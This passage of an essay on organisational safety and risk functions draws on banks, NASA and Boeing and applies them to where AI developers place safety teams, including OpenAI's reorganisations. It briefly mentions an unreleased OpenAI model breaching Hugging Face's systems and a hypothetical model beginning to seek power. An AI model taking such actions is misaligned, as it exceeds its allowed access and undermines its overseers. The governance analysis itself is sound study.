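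Anonymous voting makes it easier for a junior employee to disagree with the boss. Hydro One also gives managers a reason to be candid by directing much of its investment budget to projects that reduce risk. A manager who hides a failing transformer may lose the money to replace it. Managers are presumably also more tempted to exaggerate risks to win funds, so the company has technical experts challenge their proposals and makes managers defend them in front of their peers.

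A bank's risks can change with a single trade, so a committee that meets twice a year couldn't keep up. JP Morgan Private Bank, part of the same company as the CIO, began embedding risk managers among its investment staff in 2007. They report both to the executives running the business and to a central risk department. When a portfolio manager proposes three trades that all add to the same kind of risk, the risk manager can point this out before anyone buys anything, and they can redesign the trades together.

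Kaplan and Mikes warn that embedded risk managers may "go native" and become deal makers, and they leave it to the senior risk officer and the chief executive to prevent this. That protection is fairly weak if the chief executive is also the unit's sponsor, as Dimon was for the CIO. JPMorgan provided both a good example of embedding and a notorious failure of risk control. Their article came out in June 2012, a month after the company first disclosed the losses.

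These examples show how each arrangement can work, but the article doesn't compare accident rates or losses between firms that use different ones. Some managers object to all three because they fear that central risk staff will stifle new ideas. *Risk Management*, a later paper by Kaplan and Mikes, rejects that complaint and argues that a risk department can identify and reduce risks cost-efficiently. JPL's example supports this view to some extent, since its reviewers work on some of the most ambitious machines anyone builds.

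### NASA's safety staff

JPL's reviewers could require a project team to find more money, but the safety staff for NASA's space shuttle got most of their funding from the programme they reviewed. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit its left wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights without destroying a shuttle, and managers had grown used to it. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts.

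The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributed the accident as much to NASA's organisation and culture as to the foam that struck the shuttle. NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. But the investigators found that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, and had been largely silent in the meetings where they were supposed to act as a check.

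NASA's safety staff lacked independence for most of the agency's history. A central reliability office existed in the early 1960s, but the human spaceflight programme paid for it, and it was gone by 1963. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices. Their funding still depended on the programmes they oversaw. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency and enough staff to use it. NASA created a headquarters office and gave its head a high rank, but safety staff at the field centres still relied on other programmes for money.

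In 1990, Congress's auditors objected that the safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their funds from the activities whose safety they were responsible for judging. The auditors suggested that most NASA safety managers thought central funding would make them independent. NASA didn't adopt it, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the same problems 13 years later. A reorganisation can evidently give safety a senior title at headquarters without strengthening the position of the safety engineer in a meeting.

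Even independent checkers aren't much use if they've lost the technical knowledge to question an answer, and this was another weakness at NASA. In 1996 NASA handed most of the shuttle's daily operation and much of the responsibility for safety to a single contractor. It dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections and planned to monitor the work through reviews and statistics instead. Experienced engineers moved to other jobs, and NASA increasingly relied on the contractor to find problems.

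The record of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress created after the 1967 fire, supports the same conclusion. The panel reviewed the new contract in 1996 and concluded that the changes hadn't created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another review team warned that cost-cutting was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk. Some of the damage may not have been visible in 1996, but reviewers who work at a distance risk missing such problems.

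In 2002 a RAND-supported task force suggested a stronger check: NASA, the contractor and an independent safety organisation would each hold a "key" to every launch, and nothing could fly without all three. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent safety function should be able to halt preparations for a flight.

It recommended splitting the job in two. An independent technical authority would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver, or permission to fly without meeting a requirement. A separate safety organisation would have "line authority" over safety staff at all levels, according to the executive summary reproduced by Spaceflight Now, so they would answer to safety managers instead of the programme. Headquarters would fund both. The journalist Graham Warwick quotes the investigator Stephen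 Turcotte on the reason: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The technical authority deals with a conflict of interest that a safety office alone would miss. A shuttle manager who must meet a launch date and also controls the waivers can gain time by relaxing a requirement, and each waiver may look reasonable because the last one did no harm. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch date has less reason to see the waiver as reasonable.

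NASA built this system slowly, starting in 2003 with the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which has its own budget and brings in experts from across the agency to test other programmes' technical claims. NASA then gave its chief engineer independent technical authority, which he passed on to named specialists, each responsible for one subject. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced that scheme with one based at NASA's field centres. Engineers, safety staff and medical staff now have separate chains of authority, with funding that doesn't come from the project. Someone who disagrees with a project manager can appeal up the chain as far as the administrator.

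An early test came in June 2006, when NASA was deciding whether to launch the shuttle Discovery. Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, and Christopher Scolese, the chief engineer, both recorded a "no-go" because foam might still come off part of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. Neither appealed, partly because a crew with a damaged shuttle could have waited on the International Space Station for rescue. Discovery flew safely in July.

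Griffin heard the objection before the launch, from people senior enough to make it plainly, and he took responsibility for rejecting it. The flight was safe, though one safe flight doesn't prove that he was right. During Columbia's last flight, by contrast, the engineers studying the foam strike had little direct connection to the managers who could have acted on it. NASA's new system gave its checkers separate funding and a clear way to object, but the final decision stayed with the head of an agency that wanted to fly.

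### Boeing's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, has too few specialists to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees work among the company's engineers and receive a Boeing salary, but they are supposed to act for the FAA when they check an aircraft.

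For decades the FAA individually appointed many of the people who checked Boeing's work and dealt with them directly. In 2009 it moved Boeing to a system called organization designation authorization, under which the company chose these people and managed them in its own unit. This gave Boeing's managers more control over them.

The system let Boeing's engineers settle thousands of routine questions without delaying anyone, and they knew the aircraft far better than an official who visited occasionally. But they worked under heavy commercial pressure. Boeing wanted the 737 MAX to compete quickly with a new Airbus model and to spare airlines the cost of training their pilots in simulators. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system that the pilots had been told little about repeatedly pushed the nose down.

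In its September 2020 report on the crashes, a US House of Representatives committee described a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that some of these employees had failed to pass important safety information to the FAA. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, so officials outside the company could be under pressure too.

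Congress changed the rules that December. The FAA now has to approve each new member of the unit, and the law forbids Boeing's managers from interfering with the unit's work. Congress also required a panel of experts to review how Boeing and other aircraft manufacturers managed safety and delegated checks. The experts reported on Boeing in February 2024, after the cover over an unused door opening had blown off a 737 MAX in flight, but they had begun their review long before that accident.

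The experts made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. They found that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings used to decide whom to lay off first. Even if nobody is allowed to threaten an inspector, the inspector may notice that cooperative colleagues get better raises. Employees also doubted that Boeing's channels for reporting safety concerns would protect them.

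The FAA has since restored part of Boeing's authority. It had taken over issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years, and that September it let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production.

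Alternating weeks also makes it possible to compare the two groups of inspectors. If FAA inspectors find many more faults in their weeks than Boeing's find in theirs, and the aircraft are otherwise similar, Boeing's inspectors are probably missing some faults or letting them pass. A firm could make the same comparison for any embedded checkers by having outsiders repeat a random sample of their work. Such comparisons wouldn't reveal a danger that both groups failed to recognise.

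### Risk officers at banks

The records of one bank, one space agency and one manufacturer can show how a check failed, but not whether a different reporting line usually helps. Researchers could study that question across many firms using the financial crisis of 2007–08, because it hit almost every bank and the banks had organised their risk staff differently beforehand.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) is the most direct test of the reporting line. It compares how 372 North American banks were run in 2006 with their share returns and return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' capital) from July 2007 to the end of 2008. In 49 of the banks, a chief risk officer, the executive in charge of all the bank's risks, sat on the executive board.

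Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board of directors did significantly better in the crisis than the others, while those whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the study's other measures of how banks governed risk were not significantly related to performance. The pattern fits the authors' view that the interests of a chief executive who wants growth and a risk officer who wants restraint may conflict, and that the chief executive usually wins when the risk officer is a subordinate.

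In a 2013 study, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured the strength of banks' risk management more broadly. Their index combined several facts about a bank, including whether its chief risk officer was a senior executive and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. An early version of the study covered 74 large American bank holding companies. According to a summary by Aebi and colleagues, companies with a high index in 2006 held fewer of the riskiest mortgage securities, traded fewer derivatives, had a smaller share of bad loans in the crisis, and had less extreme losses.

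Neither study proves that placement caused the difference. A cautious board may appoint a powerful risk officer and also refuse to buy risky mortgages, in which case the bank would have avoided them even if the officer had reported to someone else. The result for officers who reported to chief executives may have a similar explanation. Before the crisis, most banks had no chief risk officer, only a head of risk who usually reported to the finance chief. Banks that created the post may have done so because they were larger or moving into more complicated business.

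Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this problem by following the same companies over several years. Comparing a company with itself removes the effect of any habit that never changes, such as a long tradition of caution. It doesn't help if the habit changes at the same time as the structure. Suppose a new chief executive grows nervous about house prices in 2005, promotes the risk officer and sells the mortgages. The chief executive's worry would then have both raised the index and lowered the risk.

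The crisis was also a single event. Hundreds of banks faced much the same fall in house prices, so the sample provides only one test of whether caution paid off. In an invented example, a cautious bank earns 12% in each good year and loses 10% in a crisis, while a bold one earns 18% and loses 50%. After five good years and a crisis, $100 becomes about $159 in the cautious bank and about $114 in the bold one. After twelve good years and a crisis, the bold bank is slightly ahead, with about $364 against $351. A study of the crisis alone would make the cautious bank look better in either case.

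Shareholders who expect a long boom might therefore prefer a weak risk officer, so having the officer report to the board is only a partial solution. Several of the studies that Aebi and colleagues review found that banks with more independent or shareholder-friendly boards did worse in the crisis, perhaps because those boards had pushed for higher returns. One study found the opposite. A risk officer who reports to the board escapes the chief executive's control but still works for people who may want more risk. If outsiders stand to bear much of the harm, a board that represents only shareholders lacks the independence that matters most to them, which is independence from shareholders.

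A risk committee that hardly meets doesn't help much either. A survey of 20 large banks, also cited by Aebi and colleagues, found that most had a dedicated risk committee in 2007, but most of these committees met very rarely and had too few members who were both independent and financially knowledgeable. The risk committee for JPMorgan's CIO had the same problem in 2012.

*The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (Ellul, 2015) reviewed this research after other scholars had identified failures of governance and risk management as key causes of the crisis. The statistics make it more likely that senior, independent risk staff reduce dangerous bets, especially when combined with the cases of NASA and JPMorgan, which show how weak risk staff fail to do so. But a firm can't use the statistics to work out how much safer it would become by changing one reporting line.

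### Three lines of checking

Many banks and other large companies combine embedded and independent checks using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published an influential version in 2013 and revised it in 2020. The first line is the operating managers, who take risks and are supposed to control them as part of their ordinary work. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set limits, advise the managers and monitor what they do. The third line is the internal auditors, who examine whether the first two lines' controls work. They report to the board or its audit committee so that no manager can suppress their findings.

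On paper, JPMorgan's CIO had all three lines. The traders and Drew were the first, the risk managers and valuation staff the second, and the bank's auditors the third. The model is appealing because an error has to get past every line. If each line independently catches 80% of serious problems, only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) will get past all three.

That calculation fails if the lines depend on one another. If the risk staff use the traders' prices and the auditors only confirm that the risk staff followed their procedure, a false price can pass through all three lines almost as easily as through one. If all three always miss the same problems, together they miss 20% instead of 0.8%. People may also take less care because they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes. If each line then catches 50% of problems instead of 80%, together they miss 12.5% even when their errors are unrelated.

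The British Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards criticised the model more severely in *Changing banking for good* (2013). It concluded that the model had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Responsibilities had become blurred, accountability had weakened, and risk and audit staff had lacked the standing to challenge the people who made the money. After a loss, a trader could blame the risk staff for approving the limit, and they could answer that the business owned the risk.

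Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, blame more specific weaknesses. Managers in the first line may earn bonuses for taking the risks they are supposed to control. Risk staff often lack independence from the business, or the skill to understand it. Internal auditors may judge risks badly when they choose what to examine. Arndorfer and Minto propose treating regulators and external auditors as a fourth line, in closer contact with the internal auditors. This would add people the bank's managers don't employ, though it would also give everyone another party to rely on instead of checking carefully themselves.

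The institute's 2020 revision dropped "defence" from the model's name and stressed cooperation between the lines. It also allows some organisations to assign second-line work to operating managers. That makes it easier for risk staff to learn what is happening, but critics who already thought the responsibilities were blurred have reason to think the revision blurs them further. Internal audit is independent of management in both versions, which is one reason some researchers have proposed it for AI developers.

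The model does at least separate jobs that a single safety department can easily confuse. Someone who helps a team design its controls shouldn't be the only one who later judges whether those controls work. The parliamentary commission wanted to keep independent risk and audit staff, but it also wanted banks to make a named senior executive answerable for each important responsibility. Britain introduced such a regime in 2016. Banks must now tell their regulators which executive is responsible for each main area, including risk, and that executive can face personal penalties for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area.

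## Which placement suits which job of an AI safety team

An AI safety team may do long-term research, test models for dangerous abilities, and advise on releases. Experience in other industries suggests a different placement for each job.

| | Long-term research | Testing | Release advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to | A research executive, with support from several others | Someone who isn't responsible for the release date | The board, or an executive with a direct line to it |
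| Budget | Fixed for several years | Set outside the team that trains the model | Set outside the team that trains the model |
| Works | In its own group, in regular contact with the training teams | Alongside the training teams | Close enough to question the testers |
| Must see | The models it studies | Each important version, before employees or customers use it | All the test results, including awkward ones |
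| May decide | What to study | What to test, and how | Whether to hold a release |

The evidence behind this table comes from carmakers, biologists, banks and a space agency, so an AI developer should treat the table as a starting point.

### Research that may take years

Long-term safety research is exploration in March's sense, and the usual reasons for protecting exploration apply to it. The biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute took four or five years to pull ahead of their peers, but AI developers release new models every few months. A safety researcher who has to show something useful for each release will sensibly choose small projects that are sure to work.

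A company makes this worse if it puts all three jobs in one safety department. Suppose a department of 40 people has 20 on long-term research, and its testers fall behind six weeks before a release. The head of the department will probably lend them ten researchers. Doing so is reasonable, as is doing it again before the next release, but by the end of the year the long-term research will have made little progress. Giving the researchers their own budget and their own head would prevent this, though the company would then have fewer people to reassign in an emergency.

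Some of this research can happen outside the leading company. *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) considers a case in which the company with the most advanced AI is careless about safety. More responsible companies that are behind it might then do more good with research the leader could adopt than by making their own models safer. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, an outside group. Rohin Shah leads Google DeepMind's safety team for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that Redwood's research had probably been more useful to his company than any other outside work.

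### Why a skunkworks is a poor model

Lockheed's engineers could build a whole aircraft by themselves, but safety researchers can rarely finish anything alone, because their methods do little good until the people who train the company's models adopt them. Shah told Wiblin that Gemini, Google's main family of models, has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, answering quickly and handling many languages. A change meant to make it safer can unexpectedly interfere with any of these, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time.

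Shah finds it harder to get known ideas into Gemini than to think of new ones. Over the past year or two, his team has increasingly needed people who would rather put an obvious improvement into the model than write a paper about the ideal one. He advises anyone proposing a safety change to spell out exactly what the company must do and why the change won't harm anything else it wants from the model. A researcher working at a secret site 30 km away, as Peugeot-Citroën's engine team did, would struggle to write such a proposal.

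This suggests dividing the research by how soon the company could use it. People working on the next model's problems should probably sit with the teams that train it. People working on systems that don't exist yet can be further away, as long as they keep talking to those teams.

A safety team also differs from a skunkworks because it may succeed by delaying a product rather than delivering one. IBM's chief executive protected the PC team because he wanted a computer to sell. An executive who protects a safety team may get bad news about the model that the year's revenue depends on, so the executive's interest in protecting the team is weakest when it has found something serious.

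Success is also hard to prove. If a company holds back a dangerous model and no accident follows, people who wanted to release it can say it was never dangerous. Manso proposed paying generously for later success in uncertain work, but a company can't easily pay people for preventing an accident. It could instead reward testers for finding real faults, including those that outsiders later confirm.

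### Testing with access but without a stake in the launch

Testers need to see a model early, because if they find a dangerous ability in the week before a launch, the company has to choose between an expensive delay and accepting the danger. They also need to know how their colleagues trained the model. Both are reasons to put testers close to the training team.

The training team shouldn't evaluate its own model, however. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who develop a model often also evaluate it. They want to release it quickly, so they may play down worrying results without realising it. Some AI developers have a separate team run further tests before release. This team can examine the whole model, but keeps its test questions hidden from the training team so that they can't prepare the model for them.

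Shah thinks safety advocates put too much emphasis on testing before every release. He expects models' abilities to grow fairly smoothly as companies add more computing power and labour, so a developer should have a decent idea of what its next model can do. He makes an exception for how readily a model does harm, such as inciting violence, because small changes in training can alter this a lot. He says Google DeepMind tests for this before every launch and won't launch a model if the results are bad enough.

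If he is right about abilities, testers could check for dangerous ones on a regular timetable and would seldom hold up a launch, which would help them get on with the product teams. But the forecasts could be wrong, and a model can be dangerous before it is released. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 was unreleased. For hazards like that, being able to examine early versions matters more than having a seat at the launch meeting.

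### Who may hold a release

Advising on release is a checking function like those at NASA and the banks, so the adviser shouldn't depend on anyone who has promised customers a release date. How much power the adviser needs is less clear. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a workshop where 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary company could handle AI more responsibly. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto an AI system without being overruled.

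If so many people held a veto, the most worried of them would effectively decide, and the company would abandon many harmless systems. A hold right is more moderate because a named person can lift the hold. That person has to do it openly and take responsibility, as NASA's administrator did when he launched Discovery over two recorded objections. A hold also protects less than a veto, because the person who can lift it may want the launch.

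### What ethics staff reported, 2019–2024

Technology companies faced similar choices when they hired people to keep their AI products fair, private and accountable. Three interview studies describe how this work went.

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, beginning in late 2019. More than half worked on their projects alone, and 11 did so as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Most of their companies acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press. When someone raised a problem, it was often unclear who should deal with it. Ethics staff who sat in product teams often had to justify their work by its effect on clicks or new users, though those numbers measured little of what they were trying to do.

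*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff. The ethics staff's coworkers were generally friendly, but product launches came first. Product managers controlled the time and money, and their teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when changing it was expensive. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get anything done, and frequent reorganisations broke these up; one intern had three bosses in three months.

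Raising a concern could also put someone's career at risk. One man, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, had started his company's work on AI ethics. He left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch one day, and nothing would protect him if he did. He also thought companies were leaving such decisions to people too junior to make them.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) found that some ethics staff had since made more progress. It draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who were doing this work or had done it in the previous three years. Many had gotten reviews, documents and software tools into their companies' standard procedures. Because ethics staff had no authority over the products, these procedures often failed to change them. Ethics staff did best when they could present a problem as a matter of legal compliance or product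 quality. That is hard to do for a hazard that breaks no law and doesn't bother customers, and some of the worst AI hazards may look like that until an accident happens.

All three studies rely on small samples of people who agreed to talk. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150, and many refused, some because they had signed confidentiality agreements. The studies record what staff thought of their work and don't count harms prevented. Most of the interviewees worked on problems such as biased algorithms, and few had the money or status that safety researchers at large AI developers have now. Still, all three studies describe people, both inside and outside product teams, who were expected to change products without the power to do so. Moving them to a different team therefore wouldn't have solved the problem.

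### The case for integration

The main argument for putting safety staff inside the training teams is that they can raise concerns early. A change that may take an afternoon while a team is deciding how to train a model could take months once the model exists. An ethics specialist interviewed by Ali and colleagues thought that most of the anger at ethics reviews arose because the reviews came late, and that early contact would prevent it. Integrated staff also know what the training team can accept, so their proposals are more likely to get into the model.

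The best reply is that staff can have all of this and still be unable to stop anything. The training team's manager can give them other work, judge them by the team's targets or leave them out of the next meeting. A company can also get many of these benefits through rules that give an independent group access to every model and a seat at design meetings, without letting that manager set the group's pay.

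### The case for independence

Dave's resignation illustrates the main argument for independence, which is that staff can report a danger without risking their careers. An independent team can also delay a launch without missing its own targets, and if its budget is protected, product teams can't take its money when a deadline approaches.

But an independent team is easy to ignore. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely arose there. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racially biased algorithms. Other product staff treated ethics as somebody else's job once there was a team for it. This suggests that reviews should be compulsory, since the managers who most need a review may be the least likely to ask for one.

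Independence also makes it harder for a safety team to find out what the rest of the company is doing. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, one person worries that a company might deliberately stop information from passing between its teams, or stop hiring people who worry about safety because it decides they cause trouble. Another replies that even without such intent, information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless the company works at it. If so, an independent team needs an explicit right to see models and results, and enough staff to use that right.

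### How much a small team would get

Shlegeris asks what ten worried employees could do in a company that is in a hurry and doesn't take misalignment seriously, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. These employees have no formal authority, and they can continue only while the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them. Their work therefore has to use few resources and must not make anyone else's job harder. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power.

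Several commenters tried to work out whether that was realistic. One started with headcount, where ten people out of about 1,000 researchers would be 1%. This commenter had persuaded Shlegeris to use a higher figure by arguing that some of the team's projects, such as training a model to make forecasts, would seem useful to people who didn't care about misalignment.

Another commenter, apparently Rohin Shah, also started at 1% but lowered his estimate to about 0.3%. He reasoned that safety staff tend to need less compute than researchers who make models more capable. The company would also presumably consider the safety staff's work less useful than other research, since otherwise other researchers would already be doing it. He thought a carefully chosen group might still get 1%.

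As an invented example, if the company had 100,000 chips and 1,000 researchers, the average would be 100 chips per researcher. With 3% of the chips, each of the ten would have 300, and with 0.3%, each would have 30. A company that cared little about their work would probably not give them three times the average. These percentages are guesses, though, and nobody in the exchange offered figures from a real company.

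In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. One commenter thought the 3% would probably be more. This is plausible because OpenAI promised a fixed amount. If a company with 100 units of compute promises 20 of them over four years, the team gets 5 a year on average. Once the company has more than about 167 units a year, 3% of the total exceeds that. A safety team at a fast-growing company should therefore ask for a share of each year's compute.

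Compute may not be the main obstacle. The commenter who estimated 0.3% thought a team could do useful work with that much. He objected more strongly to the idea that the ten could avoid making work for others. In his experience, almost every useful safety measure makes work for other people, if only because the safety team has to keep asking them for information. He later allowed that some measures might cause little enough trouble to be feasible. Someone replying to him conceded that at least a few of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. A company that wants a safety team to succeed can make this much easier by making cooperation part of other people's jobs.

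### A worked example

Like any other checker, a safety team must see a hazard, report it and get leaders to act. Its chance of stopping the hazard is the product of its chances of succeeding at each step.

| Team | Sees it | Reports it once seen | Leaders act once told | Hazard stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded, under the training team's manager | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Independent but remote | 30% | 90% | 50% | 13.5% |
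| Independent, with full access and a hold right | 70% | 90% | 80% | 50% |

A hold right raises the third factor because, if leaders do nothing, the release waits instead of going ahead. Somebody has to sign an order to lift the hold, and a busy or undecided executive may not want to.

Suppose the leaders are determined to release, and only the third factor changes. It falls to 20% for the first two teams, and to 40% for the team with the hold right because the leaders usually overrule it. The chances of stopping the hazard fall to 8%, 5% and 25%. If the leaders are instead very willing to act, the factor is 95% for all three teams and the chances rise to 38%, 26% and 60%. On these numbers, an embedded team with willing leaders does better than a well-placed team with reluctant ones.

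Placement still makes a big difference when leaders are willing, because they can't act on a danger that nobody has seen or reported. The three factors also affect one another. If leaders ignore several warnings, staff may stop giving them, which would lower the second factor along with the third.

This calculation leaves out false alarms. Suppose 5 of a company's next 100 releases are hazardous, and the team with full access also objects to 10% of the safe ones. It would report about three real hazards and hold up nine or ten harmless releases. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage each hazard would do and how long each delay lasts. Leaders who remember mostly false alarms will be quicker to overrule the team, so the right to hold a release works better if the team can settle most doubts within days.

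### Whether leaders want to act

Some people conclude that a company's leaders matter much more than its organisation chart. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed often said their main problem was a lack of support from leaders. One interviewee, Dave, was told early on that everything would change if he could get the chief executive to make fairness one of the company's main targets.

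Employees may not be able to supply that will. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Greenblatt doubts that ordinary staff at the AI developer Anthropic could do much to influence high-stakes decisions by pressuring its leaders. But he thinks new evidence could change the leaders' minds, and that how people feel about this arrangement depends largely on how much they trust those leaders. If he is right, careful research and testing may achieve more than protest, at least with leaders who are open to persuasion.

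Structure can still help, because leaders' willingness to be careful changes over time. A chief executive who sincerely wants to be careful in January may feel differently in June, when a rival has just released a better model. A hold right set up in January makes it harder to give in quickly. The executive can still abolish it, but doing so would be embarrassing because employees and directors would notice.

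Shah is sceptical of firm safety commitments in general. He told Wiblin that researchers' views of what companies should do keep changing, and that some measures popular two or three years earlier now look like mistakes. This is a good reason not to promise particular measures far in advance, but a weaker objection to deciding who may delay a release, because that person can change the tests as knowledge improves.

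### An internal audit function

If much depends on the leaders, somebody has to be able to tell the board when the leaders aren't doing their job. Schuett proposes that AI developers set up an internal audit function, like the third line of defence at many banks, to check their safety programmes and report to the board.

Most directors work part-time and depend on information from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett says a board needs a report from the chief risk officer on how large the risks are, and another from the head of internal audit on how far to trust that account. When he wrote, public information suggested that none of the leading AI developers had an internal audit function.

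Auditors could look for dangerous abilities that nobody had tested for, and challenge biased readings of test results. They could also check whether the company was following its own safety rules. Several developers have promised to pause work on a model if their safeguards are inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them good enough. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether anyone had seriously tried to find out if the safeguards were adequate.

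Schuett also wants internal audit to take reports from whistleblowers. He imagines an engineer who thinks a model is starting to seek power, and whose research head threatens to fire them for saying so. The engineer could go to the auditors, who don't answer to management and could tell the board without making dangerous details public.

One limit Schuett discusses is that auditors can slow a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months. He believes such a delay would have served society and perhaps OpenAI too, but executives may not agree. Senior managers can also informally compromise the auditors' independence, whatever the formal reporting lines, so he recommends outside assessors as well.

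The last limit is that few candidates understand both auditing and advanced AI, and there was no established method for auditing companies like these. Schuett suggests hiring some auditors and teaching them about AI, and hiring some AI governance specialists and teaching them to audit. Until they learn, a research head could probably talk them out of a valid objection.

Internal audit can come too late, as it did at JPMorgan, a problem Schuett doesn't list. An AI developer's auditors might do better if they attended meetings while a model was still in training, but they would have to take care not to become part of the team they were auditing.

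## How AI developers have placed their safety teams

Most of what outsiders know about where AI developers place their safety teams concerns OpenAI, because many leaders of its safety teams have left and the press has covered each departure. Other developers publish rules for deciding when a model is safe enough to release, but they seldom disclose who their safety staff report to.

### OpenAI's teams, 2023 to early 2026

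When OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023, it gave the team a direct tie to the company's leadership and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board. His co-lead, Jan Leike, was a well-known alignment researcher.

The promise covered four years, but the team lasted about ten months. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other directors to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. He and Leike left in May 2024. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* recounts that OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes Leike's parting complaint that safety had "taken a backseat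 to shiny products". Leike also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That same month, Fortune cited people who knew the team as saying that the team had never received anything close to the promised share.

OpenAI's Superalignment team relied largely on one man for its tie to senior leadership, and when he fell out with the chief executive, it had no one comparable to protect it. Its budget was also insecure, because nobody outside OpenAI could make the company provide the computing power it had announced. The team lasted ten months, which was far too short to show whether its research would succeed.

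OpenAI closed two smaller teams over the next two years. AGI Readiness advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. It closed in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned, saying he wanted to be more independent and to publish more freely. OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, which The Next Web calls Superalignment's successor, in February 2026 after 16 months. It gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of chief futurist, but he had reportedly left the company by August. Neither team is known to have had any power over releases.

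OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in late 2023 to test models for catastrophic risks. Its first head, the MIT professor Aleksander Mądry, was moved to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the post in the spring of 2025 and joined a healthcare team as what he called an intern. A spokesperson then told the newsletter Obsolete that OpenAI had spread preparedness work across several teams (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The company had also put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group.

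That change separated testing from advising, which has some merit because people who run a test may be slow to see its flaws. OpenAI also gave the group's chair a one-year term, to balance experience with fresh views. A short term makes it harder for the chair to become too friendly with the product teams. It also leaves the chair little time to build the standing needed to oppose a launch, and lets executives who dislike the chair's advice wait for a successor.

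### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been a vice president of research and the head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run the safety systems group since 2024, left the company. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis and reported to Glaese. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a head of research.

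According to PYMNTS, which cites Wired, Chen's reason in the memo was that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so its safety staff had more work to coordinate than ever. Chen also told Wired that safety work should have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

Critics objected that a safety team inside the research organisation would have less independence, and less power to delay a product, than one with its own reporting line to top leadership. Chen's reason for the change also supports their case, because shorter release cycles not only make coordination harder but also put more pressure on anyone who wants a delay. The safety staff now answered to an executive who was also responsible for research.

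Glaese came from alignment research and had an interest in the safety teams' work, which weakens the objection somewhat. But her new job gave her both safety and research goals. When a safety finding threatens a research deadline, the head of an independent safety department can argue for safety while someone else argues for the deadline. Glaese has to weigh both herself, possibly before anyone above her hears about the problem.

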